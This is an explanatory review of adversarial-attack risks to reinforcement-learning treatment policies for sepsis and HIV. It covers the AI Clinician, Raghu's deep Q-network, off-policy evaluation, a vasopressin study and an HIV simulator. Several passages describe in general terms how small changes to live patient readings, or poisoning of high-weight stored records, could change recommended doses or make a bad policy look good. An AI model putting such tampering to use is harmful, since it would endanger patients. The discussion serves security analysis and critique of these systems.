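# Adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning for sepsis and HIV treatment, and the risk from perturbed medical images

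## The warning about medical policies and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system to choose a sequence of actions that maximises a total reward. Medical researchers have applied it to hospital records, hoping to find better ways to choose drugs and doses. The training produces a policy, a rule for choosing a treatment based on what the system observes about a patient. Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, found a sharp rise in such research since 2020, with critical care among the most active fields.

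In the introduction to *Minimalistic Attacks*, a paper on game-playing policies, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) warned that an attacker could also mislead medical policies, such as those for sepsis care and HIV treatment. They argued that the delay between acquiring the input and acting on it in these settings gives an attacker time to work. They added that perturbed medical images, which are scans altered slightly to mislead a machine, would threaten future systems that rely on vision.

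Qu and colleagues ran their experiments on six Atari video games, not on medical systems, and made policies play badly by changing a few pixels on the screen. They discuss medical policies only to explain why the work matters. The game policies worked from images, while the sepsis and HIV policies of the time worked from numbers such as blood pressure and laboratory results. The experiments are therefore more relevant to the vision systems that Qu and colleagues expected in future than to the medical policies that already existed.

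Huang and colleagues had already shown that adversarial attacks work on neural-network policies, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025). That paper attacks a medical RL system that runs a patient questionnaire, and *Actor Critic with Experience Replay-based automatic treatment planning for prostate cancer* (2025) attacks one that plans radiotherapy, but neither system treats sepsis or HIV.

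### Why sepsis and HIV involve sequences of decisions

In sepsis, the immune system's extreme response to an infection damages the body's own organs, according to the World Health Organization fact sheet *Sepsis* (2024). *Global, regional, and national sepsis incidence and mortality, 1990–2021* estimates that there were 166 million cases and 21.4 million deaths in 2021, nearly a third of all deaths worldwide. Doctors give antibiotics and fluids, then repeatedly adjust the treatment over hours and days based on how the patient responds.

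HIV is a virus that attacks the immune system. A combination of antiretroviral drugs can suppress it for decades but does not cure it. According to UNAIDS's *Global HIV & AIDS statistics* (2026), 41.0 million people were living with the virus in 2025, and 32.1 million of them were on treatment. Doctors choose a combination, measure the virus in the blood and switch drugs if it returns. Each choice limits later ones, because a virus that has become resistant to one drug may also resist similar drugs.

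A sepsis treatment decision may be out of date within the hour, whereas an HIV patient may stay on one drug combination for years. An argument about delay could therefore easily apply to one disease but not the other.

### One patient as a Markov decision process

A hypothetical 58-year-old man weighing 70 kg is in intensive care with pneumonia that has led to septic shock. His mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat) is 58 mm Hg. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's international treatment guideline (2026) recommends an initial target of 65 mm Hg. It suggests giving at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram in the first three hours, which for him is 2.1 litres, and then vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) if the pressure stays low.

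After that, if his organs still receive too little blood, the Surviving Sepsis Campaign accepts either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid, based on evidence it rates as low in certainty. Researchers hope a learned policy could improve open choices like this one.

They usually describe the problem as a Markov decision process. Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, define it by five components, which look like this for the man with pneumonia:

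- The state is his true condition at a given moment.
- An action is what the doctors do during one time step, the fixed interval into which researchers group the data. Suppose that a step lasts four hours and that there are three options: wait, give another 500 mL of fluid, or start norepinephrine, the guideline's first-choice vasopressor.
- The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* likens it to a prognosis.
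- The reward is a number that scores the result. Here it is 1 if he leaves hospital alive and 0 otherwise, though many designs also reward improvement along the way.
- The discount factor, written γ, lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that arrive later. If discharge is twelve steps away, a γ of 0.99 leaves survival worth about 0.89 today. A γ of 0.5 leaves it worth about 0.0002, and training would then all but ignore whether he lives.

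The value of a state is the total discounted reward that a policy can expect from there onwards. For a policy π that starts in state s and collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, it is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = E\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen to the patient. A related quantity, the Q-value, scores a single action: it is the expected total if the doctors take that action now and the best available actions afterwards.

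An example with invented numbers shows how a policy uses Q-values to choose a treatment. Suppose that giving the man more fluid has a 50% chance of stabilising him, a state worth 0.9, and a 50% chance of causing fluid to build up in his lungs, a state worth 0.4. With no immediate reward and a γ of 0.99, the Q-value of fluid is 0.99 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 0.64. Suppose that norepinephrine has a 70% chance of stabilising him and a 30% chance of leaving him in shock, a state worth 0.2. Its Q-value is about 0.68. If waiting has a lower Q-value than both, a policy that always takes the highest Q-value starts norepinephrine. The two treatments differ by only about 0.04, and the output may not show the doctor this difference.

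The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. Hospital data don't satisfy it very well. The policy receives only an observation, the recorded data that stand in for the man's true condition. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* states that its recorded state only approximates the patient's condition, and that earlier treatment and the clinicians' judgement may be partly missing from it. The paper also notes that its 24-hour steps can miss a rapid collapse in blood pressure.

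An attacker can exploit the gap between state and observation. Changing the recorded pressure doesn't affect the man's arteries, but it can change the drug he gets, and his body responds to that drug. One false reading can therefore disrupt the rest of his treatment, or it can do little lasting harm if the next accurate reading arrives in time to correct the error.

### Learning and grading a policy from old records

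Medical researchers mostly use offline RL, which learns only from past records, because they can't let a system learn by trial and error on septic patients as it could in a game. Offline learning is possible because some algorithms are off-policy. Yu and colleagues explain that such algorithms can estimate the value of one policy from data that a different policy produced. In a hospital, the policy that produced the data is the way doctors were treating patients at the time.

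The same restriction applies to testing. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would do from records of treatment that other people chose. One common method is importance sampling, which re-weights those records. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Learn Optimal Regimen Plan for Alzheimer’s Disease* used it to compare a learned drug policy with the clinicians' own. Suppose doctors started norepinephrine in one in five patients like the man with pneumonia, and the new policy would always start it. Each patient who got the drug then counts five times (1 divided by 0.2), and the others don't count at all. The weights multiply over several steps, so three such decisions in a row give a patient a weight of 125, and a handful of records can determine the whole estimate.

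*ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, discusses a 2025 study of more than 14,000 patients in which a learned policy chose when to start vasopressin, a vasopressor. The study projected that the odds of death would have been about a fifth lower (an odds ratio of 0.81) if doctors had followed the policy. This projection depends on the records containing every factor that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' survival, an assumption that *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* calls rarely true. That review advises clinicians to treat most such outputs as hypotheses and to make the decisions themselves.

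Measuring the harm an attack does by altering an input requires knowing how good the recommendation was for the unaltered input. For medical policies, that baseline is an estimate.

### Altering a live input and poisoning stored records

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model give a wrong output. Ordinary errors, such as wrong readings from a faulty sensor, hit the model's weak points only by accident.

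The perturbation budget limits how much an attacker may change the input. Researchers often write it as epsilon (ε), the most that any single number in the input may change. Other budgets limit how many numbers may change or the overall size of the change. Qu and colleagues were mainly interested in how few pixels an attacker needs to change. In the radiotherapy test, *Actor Critic with Experience Replay-based automatic treatment planning for prostate cancer* set ε to 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1.

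These figures mean little until someone converts them into clinical units. If a sepsis policy receives blood pressure on a scale where 40 mm Hg is 0 and 140 is 1, the smallest budget would move the reading by 0.1 mm Hg, which no doctor would care about. The middle one would move it by 1 mm Hg, well within the 5 mm Hg of leeway that the Surviving Sepsis Campaign allows around its target. The largest would move it by 10 mm Hg and turn the man's 58 into 68, so that a patient in shock appears to have reached his target. Any sensible policy might respond to a change that large, as might any doctor who trusted the chart, so an attack that needs it is better evidence of a weakness in the record system than in RL.

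Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's internal weights and can calculate which change will do the most damage. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs and must find an attack by trial. A grey-box attacker falls in between, for example by knowing the model's design but not its weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference document from the US standards institute NIST, describes white-box tests as a way to test a system against the worst case, and black-box attacks as more practical. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. An attacker can also train a substitute model, develop the attack on it, and then use that attack on the real model. Qu and colleagues assumed black-box access, and the radiotherapy test assumed white-box access, so success in one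 doesn't directly imply success in the other.

All of this concerns live input, the data about one patient that a trained policy receives. Vassilev and colleagues call tampering with such input evasion, and separate it from data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or modifies training records. Raising tonight's blood pressure reading for the man with pneumonia is evasion, and it affects his treatment. If an attacker instead poisoned the training data by altering a thousand old records so that norepinephrine appears to kill people, a policy trained on them could withhold the drug from patients whose live readings are all correct.

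Offline RL creates more opportunities for poisoning because researchers use stored records to evaluate policies as well as to train them. Someone who altered the right few records, perhaps ones with a weight of 125, could make a bad policy look good without changing the policy itself. The 2019 warning is about live inputs, so evidence about poisoned records can't confirm it.

### The claims inside the warning

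The warning runs together three claims that can be true or false separately:

1. Small changes to the input are enough to alter a treatment.
2. The delay between measurement and treatment helps the attacker.
3. Policies that read medical images would be in more danger.

The Atari results support the claim about small changes, but only for games. A sepsis policy receives far fewer numbers than a screen has pixels, and a nurse would understand most of them, so a "small" change has to be clinically small. The resulting change in action also has to matter. Moving a patient to the neighbouring dose differs from withholding a vasopressor in shock, but both add one to a count of changed actions.

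Delay could give an attacker more time to compute a perturbation and to reach the data. The computing time probably matters less than the access, since a white-box attacker can calculate a simple perturbation in well under a second. Even a four-hour delay doesn't help an attacker who can't write to the record. Those hours also bring new measurements and give staff a chance to notice that something is wrong.

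The claim about images is a forecast, and it depends on treatment policies that take images as input. It should be taken seriously because pixel values vary almost continuously. As Vassilev and colleagues note, this lets attackers apply gradient-based methods (which calculate the change that most affects the output) to them directly, and the result can be invisible to a person. In network security, where the data must obey strict rules, researchers found that attacks borrowed from continuous data produced impossible inputs. Patient records also have rules, such as that diastolic pressure can't exceed systolic. But a future policy would probably read scans alongside the numbers, and the evidence that Vassilev and colleagues collect on combining types of data is split. Some papers find that it gives a model some resilience, while others find that an attacker can defeat the model by perturbing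 all the types at once.

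## How sepsis policies turn patient records into doses

Researchers had already trained two of the best-known sepsis policies by the time Qu and colleagues published their warning. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to recommend treatment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented the AI Clinician in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Both teams used MIMIC-III, an open database of about 61,500 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital, and both policies recommend a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor every four hours.

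Both policies take numbers as input, drawn from 48 variables per patient, such as age, vital signs, laboratory results and urine output. The man with pneumonia would probably have had a chest X-ray, but neither policy takes images, so an attacker would have to change the numbers.

### From bedside readings to 48 numbers

Suppose the monitor recorded the man's mean arterial pressure as 64, 60, 56 and 52 mm Hg over the last four hours. Both teams average such readings within a time step, so the four readings become 58, the same as if his pressure had held steady at 58. They add up quantities such as urine output instead. Averaging also weakens the effect of tampering, because an attacker who raises one of the four readings by 10 mm Hg raises the policy's input by only 2.5.

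Laboratory tests are done less often than blood pressure readings, so many time steps contain no new result. The AI Clinician's developers carried the last result forward for a limited time, which depended on the test, and used data from similar patients to estimate any values still missing. A false blood pressure reading therefore drops out at the next step, but a false lactate result (lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen) could stay in the input until the next lactate test.

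The developers also looked for outliers, corrected errors such as temperatures recorded in Fahrenheit, and capped values at clinically plausible limits. Checks like these would catch a blood pressure of 580 but not a change from 58 to 68.

Some of the inputs depend on others. Raghu and colleagues' list includes the shock index, which is the heart rate divided by the systolic pressure, and the SOFA score, which grades the failure of six organ systems on a scale from 0 to 24. One altered reading can therefore change several inputs at once. Anyone who tests a policy by altering its 48 inputs separately, without recalculating these scores, may be testing it on a combination of values that no patient could have.

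Finally, the AI Clinician's developers put the variables on a common scale, because a sodium level of 140 would otherwise outweigh a lactate of 3. They expressed most values as a number of standard deviations from the average, after taking logarithms of the skewed ones. If the average pressure in the records were 78 mm Hg with a standard deviation of 10, the man's 58 would become −2.

### The AI Clinician's 750 states

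The AI Clinician does not use these scaled numbers directly. Its developers sorted the training records into 750 clusters of similar patients with an algorithm called k-means++, and each cluster serves as one state. The software assigns a new patient to whichever cluster has the nearest centre:

$$\text{state}(x) = \arg\min_{k} \lVert x - c_k \rVert^2$$

Here x is the patient's list of scaled numbers and c_k is the centre of cluster k. Everyone in a cluster gets the same recommendation. A small change to the man's record can therefore change his dose only if it moves him closest to a different centre, and even then the new cluster may have the same recommended dose.

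The number 750 is a compromise, since more clusters would separate patients more finely but leave less data in each. The training set held 13,666 patients with about 14 time steps each, or roughly 260 time steps per cluster. Divided among the 25 treatments the policy can choose from, that leaves about ten examples of each treatment in each cluster. Doctors choose some treatments far more often than others, so many combinations of cluster and treatment must have fewer.

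The developers estimated the transition function by counting. If doctors gave a certain treatment 40 times in one state, and patients then moved to a particular second state in 10 of those cases, the estimated probability of that move is 0.25. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which restricts the policy to treatments that doctors had used repeatedly.

The only reward comes at the end: +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies, measured at 90 days in MIMIC-III, and the discount factor is 0.99. The Q-value of a treatment a in state s is then

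$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\left[R(s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

where T is the estimated probability of moving to state s′, R is the reward for arriving there and V is the value of being there. The earlier example, in which norepinephrine scored 0.68, used this calculation with two possible next states. The AI Clinician has 752, because death and discharge count as states too. To find the policy, its developers started with a random one, calculated the value of every state under it, switched each state to its best treatment, and repeated this until nothing changed.

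### The grid of 25 doses

Each policy chooses from five levels of fluid and five levels of vasopressor. Level one is no drug. The other four come from the doses that doctors gave in the records, divided into quarters from lowest to highest. The fluid level refers to the total volume over four hours, and the vasopressor level to the highest rate during that time, with other drugs converted to an equivalent dose of norepinephrine. For the AI Clinician, the boundaries and the numbers of the 25 actions are:

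| Fluid over four hours | No vasopressor | Up to 0.08 µg/kg/min | 0.08–0.22 µg/kg/min | 0.22–0.45 µg/kg/min | Above 0.45 µg/kg/min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1–50 mL | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 50–180 mL | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| 180–530 mL | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Above 530 mL | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 |

If the policy picks action 12 for the man with pneumonia, the system suggests the median dose in each of the two ranges. At his weight of 70 kg, that means a small volume of fluid and less than 5.6 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute.

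The grid's divisions don't consistently match clinically important differences in dose. A change from 170 to 190 mL of fluid counts as a new action, although no doctor would care about the difference. But the highest fluid level has no upper limit, so 600 mL and the 2.1 litres that the guideline suggests for this man at the outset are the same action. An experimenter who counts changed actions after an attack could therefore be counting trivial differences, and the policy cannot represent some of the serious ones.

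### Raghu and colleagues' continuous version

Raghu and colleagues skipped the clustering and fed the 48 numbers for each time step straight into a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates a Q-value for each of the 25 actions. The policy takes the action with the highest estimate. Their network was small by current standards, with two hidden layers of 128 units. They trained it on 17,898 patients, of whom 2,315 died in hospital.

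The network learns from one recorded time step at a time. Training moves its Q-value for the treatment the doctor gave towards a target, which is the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Taking the highest of several noisy estimates tends to overestimate that value. To reduce this error, the team used a "double" network, in which one copy picks the next action and another scores it. They also used a "dueling" design, which estimates separately how good the patient's condition is and how much better or worse each treatment would make it. Patients differ much more in their condition than treatments differ in their effects, so without this separation the differences between treatments could be hard to detect.

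Their reward is also more elaborate. Survival earns +15 and death −15, but the network also receives a reward at every intermediate step:

- −0.025 if the SOFA score is above zero and has not changed
- −0.125 for each point by which the SOFA score has risen, and the same amount in credit for each point by which it has fallen
- −2 × tanh(change in lactate), where tanh is a function that flattens out, so that the term can't go beyond 2 in either direction.

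Suppose that the man's SOFA score rises from 9 to 10 and his lactate from 3 to 4 mmol/L. The SOFA term in the reward is −0.125 and the lactate term is about −1.52, so the rise in lactate counts about twelve times as much as the one-point rise in the organ failure score. Raghu and colleagues chose these weights after trying several, to keep the intermediate rewards from outweighing the reward for survival. A false lactate result in the training records would alter both the policy's input and the reward, but one in tonight's record would alter only the input, because a trained policy no longer uses the reward.

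The two designs would also require different attacks. In the network, nearly any change to an input moves all 25 Q-values a little, and a white-box attacker can calculate which change moves them most. The AI Clinician's recommendation can change only when a patient's record moves to another cluster, so an attacker would look for the nearest cluster with a different recommendation. Neither team tested for attacks.

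Raghu and colleagues found that in patients with SOFA scores from 5 to 15, mortality was lowest when the doctors' doses had matched the network's recommendations. This did not hold for scores above 15, and the team advised against relying on the policy for those patients, probably because there were too few of them to learn from. A wrong dose is also most dangerous for these patients.

### The estimated benefit of the AI Clinician

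Komorowski's team tested the AI Clinician on records of 79,073 other admissions, from 128 intensive care units across the United States. Off-policy evaluation estimated a median value of 56.9 for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's policy, on the scale from −100 to +100. The policy recommended less fluid than doctors gave, and recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors gave them 17% of the time.

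Without discounting, a value of 84.5 means that about 92% of patients survive, and discounting would make the implied figure higher. About 84% of the patients actually survived to leave hospital, so the estimate implies that better doses of fluid and vasopressor would have prevented at least half of the deaths. The same paper describes 10 to 15 years in which every new treatment meant to reduce sepsis mortality had failed. A benefit this large is probably partly a product of the method.

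The method was a form of importance sampling. To keep every patient in the calculation, the team treated the policy as if it took its recommended action 99% of the time and one of the other 24 actions the remaining 1%. A patient whose doctor chose the recommended treatment still gets nearly the full weight, about 5 in the earlier one-in-five example. If the doctor instead gave a treatment that 30% of such patients received, the weight is about 0.001. A single disagreement therefore nearly removes a patient from the estimate, which depends mostly on patients whose doctors repeatedly agreed with the policy.

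Jeter, Josef and colleagues published a critique of the AI Clinician in 2019, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues answered point by point in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). The most telling exchange concerned a "zero-drug" policy of never giving either drug, which scored better than the doctors' actual treatment in most runs. Komorowski and colleagues replied that evaluating this policy discards everyone who received a drug, leaving only the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician could not be benefiting from this because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give.

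That reply explains the zero-drug result, but it also confirms that the method can give a harmful policy a high score by selecting healthier patients. Because the vasopressor doses are high, this selection probably doesn't explain the AI Clinician's whole advantage. But among patients on vasopressors, those whose doctors agreed with the policy may still have been the ones who were recovering.

Komorowski and colleagues argued other points well. Jeter's team had trained its own model on 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, so its results were not a failed replication of the original. One patient's chart, in which the team's model gave doses that looked wrong, was also weak evidence about the original model.

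Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks, though. They reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended treatment. In the other 237 states, at most 5% had, so each matching patient carries a weight of about 20 or more for that step. They also simulated 2.5 million patients and got a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. But the simulated patients received the doctors' treatments, so the match doesn't show that the model can predict what would happen under new treatments.

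Other systems share this evaluation problem. *Position* (2024), which calls for a critical reassessment of the field, ran more than 17,000 experiments on public sepsis data and reported that random treatment sometimes beat RL policies, depending on the reward and the evaluation method. Researchers still rely on importance sampling. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used it on 6,928 patients from MIMIC-IV, the newer version of the database.

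### How design choices change the doses

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) avoided the evaluation problem by asking the simpler question of whether a policy built slightly differently would recommend the same doses. They trained a network similar to Raghu's on 7,956 MIMIC-III patients, changed one design choice at a time, and compared how often each version recommended each of the 25 actions.

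The largest effect came from leaving past treatment out of the patient's state, as earlier deep Q-network studies of sepsis had done. The policy then recommended a vasopressor at every time step, and its average doses rose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 for vasopressors and 1.7 to 3.1 for fluid. Lu and colleagues explain convincingly that fluid does harm as it accumulates, and that doctors give less once a patient has had a lot. A policy with no record of earlier doses can't link the harm to them, so it always overestimates the benefit of more treatment.

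Other effects have no such explanation. The team tried two standard types of neural network for summarising each patient's history, LSTM and GRU, which perform about equally well on many tasks. The GRU version recommended fluid significantly more often. When the team also left out past treatment, it recommended the maximum dose of both drugs most of the time. Rewarding long-term survival instead of short-term changes in prognosis also made the policy more aggressive, and one version gave the maximum fluid dose 40% of the time. Using four-hour time steps instead of one-hour steps raised vasopressor use by 40%.

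Even changing the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets a network's starting weights, noticeably changed the vasopressor doses that the policy recommended. The resulting policies had similar estimated values, so the researchers had no good way to tell which was best.

Lu and colleagues also found that the policies recommended aggressive treatment for the wrong patients. The policies were five to seven times as likely as doctors to recommend vasopressors for patients with SOFA scores below 5. They rarely recommended the maximum dose of both drugs for the sickest patients, though doctors commonly gave it.

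A bias in the records probably causes the undertreatment. Doctors give the highest doses to the patients who are closest to death, and many of those patients die anyway. Suppose two patients have the same 48 numbers, but one has cold, mottled skin, which the numbers don't capture. The doctor gives that patient more norepinephrine, and the patient dies. An algorithm that learns only from the numbers can't distinguish the two patients, except that the one who died received a higher dose. Given enough cases like this, it will learn to avoid aggressive treatment where patients need it. Statisticians call this confounding by indication. It doesn't push every policy toward lower doses, as the AI Clinician's tendency to recommend vasopressors shows.

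This instability makes attacks harder to test. If retraining with a new seed already changes many of the recommended doses, changing a similar share with an attack is little evidence of a weakness specific to attacks. Policies with different doses and nearly equal estimated values also suggest that the leading treatments often have similar Q-values, so a small change to the input could swap them. But an attacker without access to the real policy would have to practise on a substitute, which may recommend different doses if it was trained from a different seed.

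A policy can also become less stable on new hospital data. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026), which audits policies by altering patients' data, found that one policy became more sensitive when applied to MIMIC-IV without retraining.

### The vasopressin study

The strongest recent evidence for a sepsis policy comes from the vasopressin study mentioned earlier, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, JAMA, 2025). Its policy decides only when a patient already on norepinephrine should also start vasopressin, a much narrower question than the AI Clinician's developers asked. It chooses between two actions, starting vasopressin or not, every hour for up to 120 hours. Its inputs are again numbers, including 14 measurements that change over time, such as vital signs and laboratory results.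 The reward combines survival with changes in blood pressure, lactate, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose.

The team trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it on another 628 from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 others. At the 227 other hospitals, the policy recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, whereas doctors had given it to 31%. It also recommended starting earlier, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 µg/kg/min instead of 0.37. The odds ratio for death in hospital was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

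This study is better than its predecessors because it uses several independent sets of hospitals, and because Kalimouttou and colleagues published the checks that went against them. The result was no longer statistically significant with two-hour time steps, or when every part of the reward had equal weight. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 moved the odds ratio to 0.91, with a confidence interval that included 1. They also calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it raised both mortality and the chance of treatment matching the policy by a little over 45%. The data didn't include the source of the infection or how soon doctors controlled it, and such factors could plausibly have effects that large.

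The policy's apparent benefit is larger than that suggested by randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, so *ABC’S of AI* advises caution. It reports a relative risk of death of 0.95 in those trials, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.04, and adds that the timing of the drug might explain some of the gap.

A randomised trial may answer part of the question without RL. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes a comparison, in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho, of starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of 0.1 µg/kg/min and waiting until 0.4 µg/kg/min. If starting earlier saves lives, that would support the direction of the policy's advice, but not its choices for individual patients.

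### How close these policies are to patients

Nobody has tested the vasopressin policy on live patients, and Kalimouttou and colleagues write that bedside use would first require randomised trials. The AI Clinician has come somewhat closer to live testing, since Imperial College London, where part of its team works, planned two studies with it in British hospitals.

The UK Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes the first study as a "passive evaluation". According to the registry text on the website Syfrah, the investigators ran the system in "shadow mode", showing batches of pseudonymised patient data to off-duty intensive care clinicians so that the advice could not affect anyone's treatment. They used the study to check the system's safety on current British patients and to develop software that connects it to live hospital records.

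In the second study, XP2, they planned to run the AI Clinician in real time on bedside computers in four intensive care units. AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2* lists a target of 64 participants and planned dates of February to June 2023. That entry dates from February 2023 and gives the study's status as unknown, while ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* still lists it as not yet enrolling. No results seem to have appeared, and it is unclear whether the study ever started. XP2 would have been more relevant than XP1 to the 2019 warning, because a live connection to the hospital record would let a tampered reading reach the policy while there was still time to act on its advice.

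None of these systems gives doses without a clinician. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready" for closed-loop use, in which a machine would set the doses itself. They pointed to other teams' automatic controllers for fluids or vasopressors, which had been tested in pigs and in surgical patients. Those controllers adjust treatment to reach a set target, such as a blood pressure, rather than following a policy learned from sepsis records. A tampered input to a sepsis policy could at most produce a bad suggestion, which would change treatment only if a clinician followed it.

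## How HIV policies choose drugs, and how altered records distort their evaluation

Some researchers train HIV policies on simulated patients, whose biology is represented by a few equations, and others train them on the records of real patients. The main experiment on tampering with HIV data used simulated patients, so its relevance depends partly on how closely the simulation resembles HIV care.

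### A patient made of six numbers

Adams, Banks and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Multidrug Therapies for HIV*, published the equations behind the simulator. Their patient consists of six quantities, each measured per millilitre:

- healthy CD4 T cells, the immune cells that HIV mainly attacks
- healthy macrophages, another type of immune cell that HIV infects
- infected CD4 T cells
- infected macrophages
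- free virus particles
- cytotoxic T cells, which kill infected cells.

The model has two types of drug. Reverse transcriptase inhibitors stop the virus from infecting new cells, and protease inhibitors stop infected cells from producing working virus. The equation for healthy CD4 cells shows how a drug enters the model:

$$\frac{dT_1}{dt} = \lambda_1 - d_1 T_1 - (1-\varepsilon_1)\,k_1 V T_1$$

The body makes new cells at the rate λ₁ (10,000 a day), a fraction d₁ (1%) of the existing cells T₁ die each day, and the virus V infects others at a rate set by k₁. The drug's effectiveness, ε₁, is 0.7 when the patient takes the reverse transcriptase inhibitor and 0 otherwise. (It has nothing to do with the epsilon of a perturbation budget.)

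An untreated patient can settle into either of two stable conditions. The "unhealthy" one has about 164,000 healthy CD4 cells, 64,000 virus particles and only 24 cytotoxic cells. Each day the virus infects about 8,360 CD4 cells and another 1,640 die naturally, so losses match the 10,000 new cells. Starting the reverse transcriptase inhibitor cuts new infections to about 2,500 a day, and the CD4 count starts to rise. In the "healthy" condition, 415 virus particles remain, but about 353,000 cytotoxic cells keep the virus under control without drugs.

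Treatment in the simulator aims to move the patient from the unhealthy condition to the healthy one. This is difficult because infected cells stimulate cytotoxic cells to multiply, but too many infected cells impair them. With the published parameters, cytotoxic cells increase only while there are between about 82 and 1,218 infected cells per millilitre, and the unhealthy patient has about 12,000. A schedule of drugs and breaks can bring the infected cell count into this range and keep it there long enough for the immune response to build up.

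### What the simulated policy learns

*Clinical data based optimal STI strategies for HIV* (Ernst, Stan and colleagues, 2006) used these equations to test whether RL could find such a schedule. "STI" stands for structured treatment interruption, a planned break from the drugs. Every five days, the policy uses the six numbers to choose one of four actions: both drugs, either one alone, or neither.

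Ernst and colleagues defined a cost to minimise, which amounts to a reward with the sign reversed. Written as a reward, it is

$$r = 1000\,E - 0.1\,V - 20000\,\varepsilon_1^2 - 2000\,\varepsilon_2^2$$

where E is the number of cytotoxic cells and ε₂ is 0.3 when the patient takes the protease inhibitor. The drug terms stand for side effects and expense. They come to 9,800 for five days of the reverse transcriptase inhibitor and 180 for the protease inhibitor.

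These penalties are tiny compared with the reward for cytotoxic cells. The reward for ten extra cells per millilitre offsets the penalty for five days of the more heavily penalised drug. The total reward per step is about 353 million in the healthy condition, against about 18,000 in the unhealthy one without drugs. In effect, the policy learns to build up cytotoxic cells, even if that means a good deal of virus along the way. With a discount factor of 0.98 per step, a reward one year away keeps about 23% of its value, so a slow route to the healthy condition is still worthwhile.

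The team trained the policy with fitted Q iteration, which uses the same kind of learning target as Raghu and colleagues' deep Q-network, but with costs in place of rewards. It uses an ensemble of 50 decision trees instead of a neural network, and the team refitted the ensemble over 400 rounds. The policy chooses the drugs with the lowest predicted total cost.

The first 30 simulated patients received random drugs for 1,000 days. The next 30 received the partly trained policy's choice 85% of the time and a random choice otherwise, and the team repeated this until it had 300 patients and 60,000 recorded steps. Because the policy helped generate its own training data, this wasn't strictly offline RL.

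The final policy treated the patient for about 380 days, with some breaks, and then stopped both drugs permanently. The patient moved to the healthy condition. Even a policy trained on ten patients scored better than constant treatment or no treatment.

Constant treatment does badly partly because the simulated drugs are weak. The published parameters imply that one infected cell in an otherwise healthy patient would lead to about 8 new infected cells without drugs and about 2.5 with both drugs. The simulated virus therefore keeps spreading during treatment, whereas real combination therapy can suppress HIV. The equations also include only one strain of virus, so the simulated virus can't become resistant.

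All 300 patients were also biologically identical. Adams and colleagues showed that raising one immune parameter from 0.3 to 0.4 is enough for a patient to control the virus without treatment. Ernst and colleagues expected variation between patients to be a problem when treating real people. They also noted that clinics could not count healthy and infected cells separately, although the policy needs both counts, and that faulty measurements or missed doses could seriously degrade the results. They suggested filtering out badly corrupted data, but they had ordinary errors in mind, not deliberate attacks.

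### What trials found about stopping treatment

Planned breaks from HIV treatment were a serious idea in 2004 because the drugs had unpleasant side effects, patients missed doses, and a few people had kept the virus under control after stopping. Adams and colleagues cite the "Berlin patient", who interrupted treatment twice and then needed no more drugs. They also cite a study in which five of eight patients stayed off treatment for five to nine months with little virus in their blood.

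The SMART trial, published in 2006, tested treatment breaks on a much larger scale. Its investigators randomly assigned 5,472 people with CD4 counts above 350 per cubic millimetre to continuous or interrupted treatment. The interruption group stopped the drugs until their count fell below 250, then took them until it rose above 350 again. Over an average of 16 months, 120 people in this group died or developed an opportunistic disease (an illness that mainly affects people with weakened immune systems), compared with 47 in the continuous group. The hazard ratio was 2.6 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.7).

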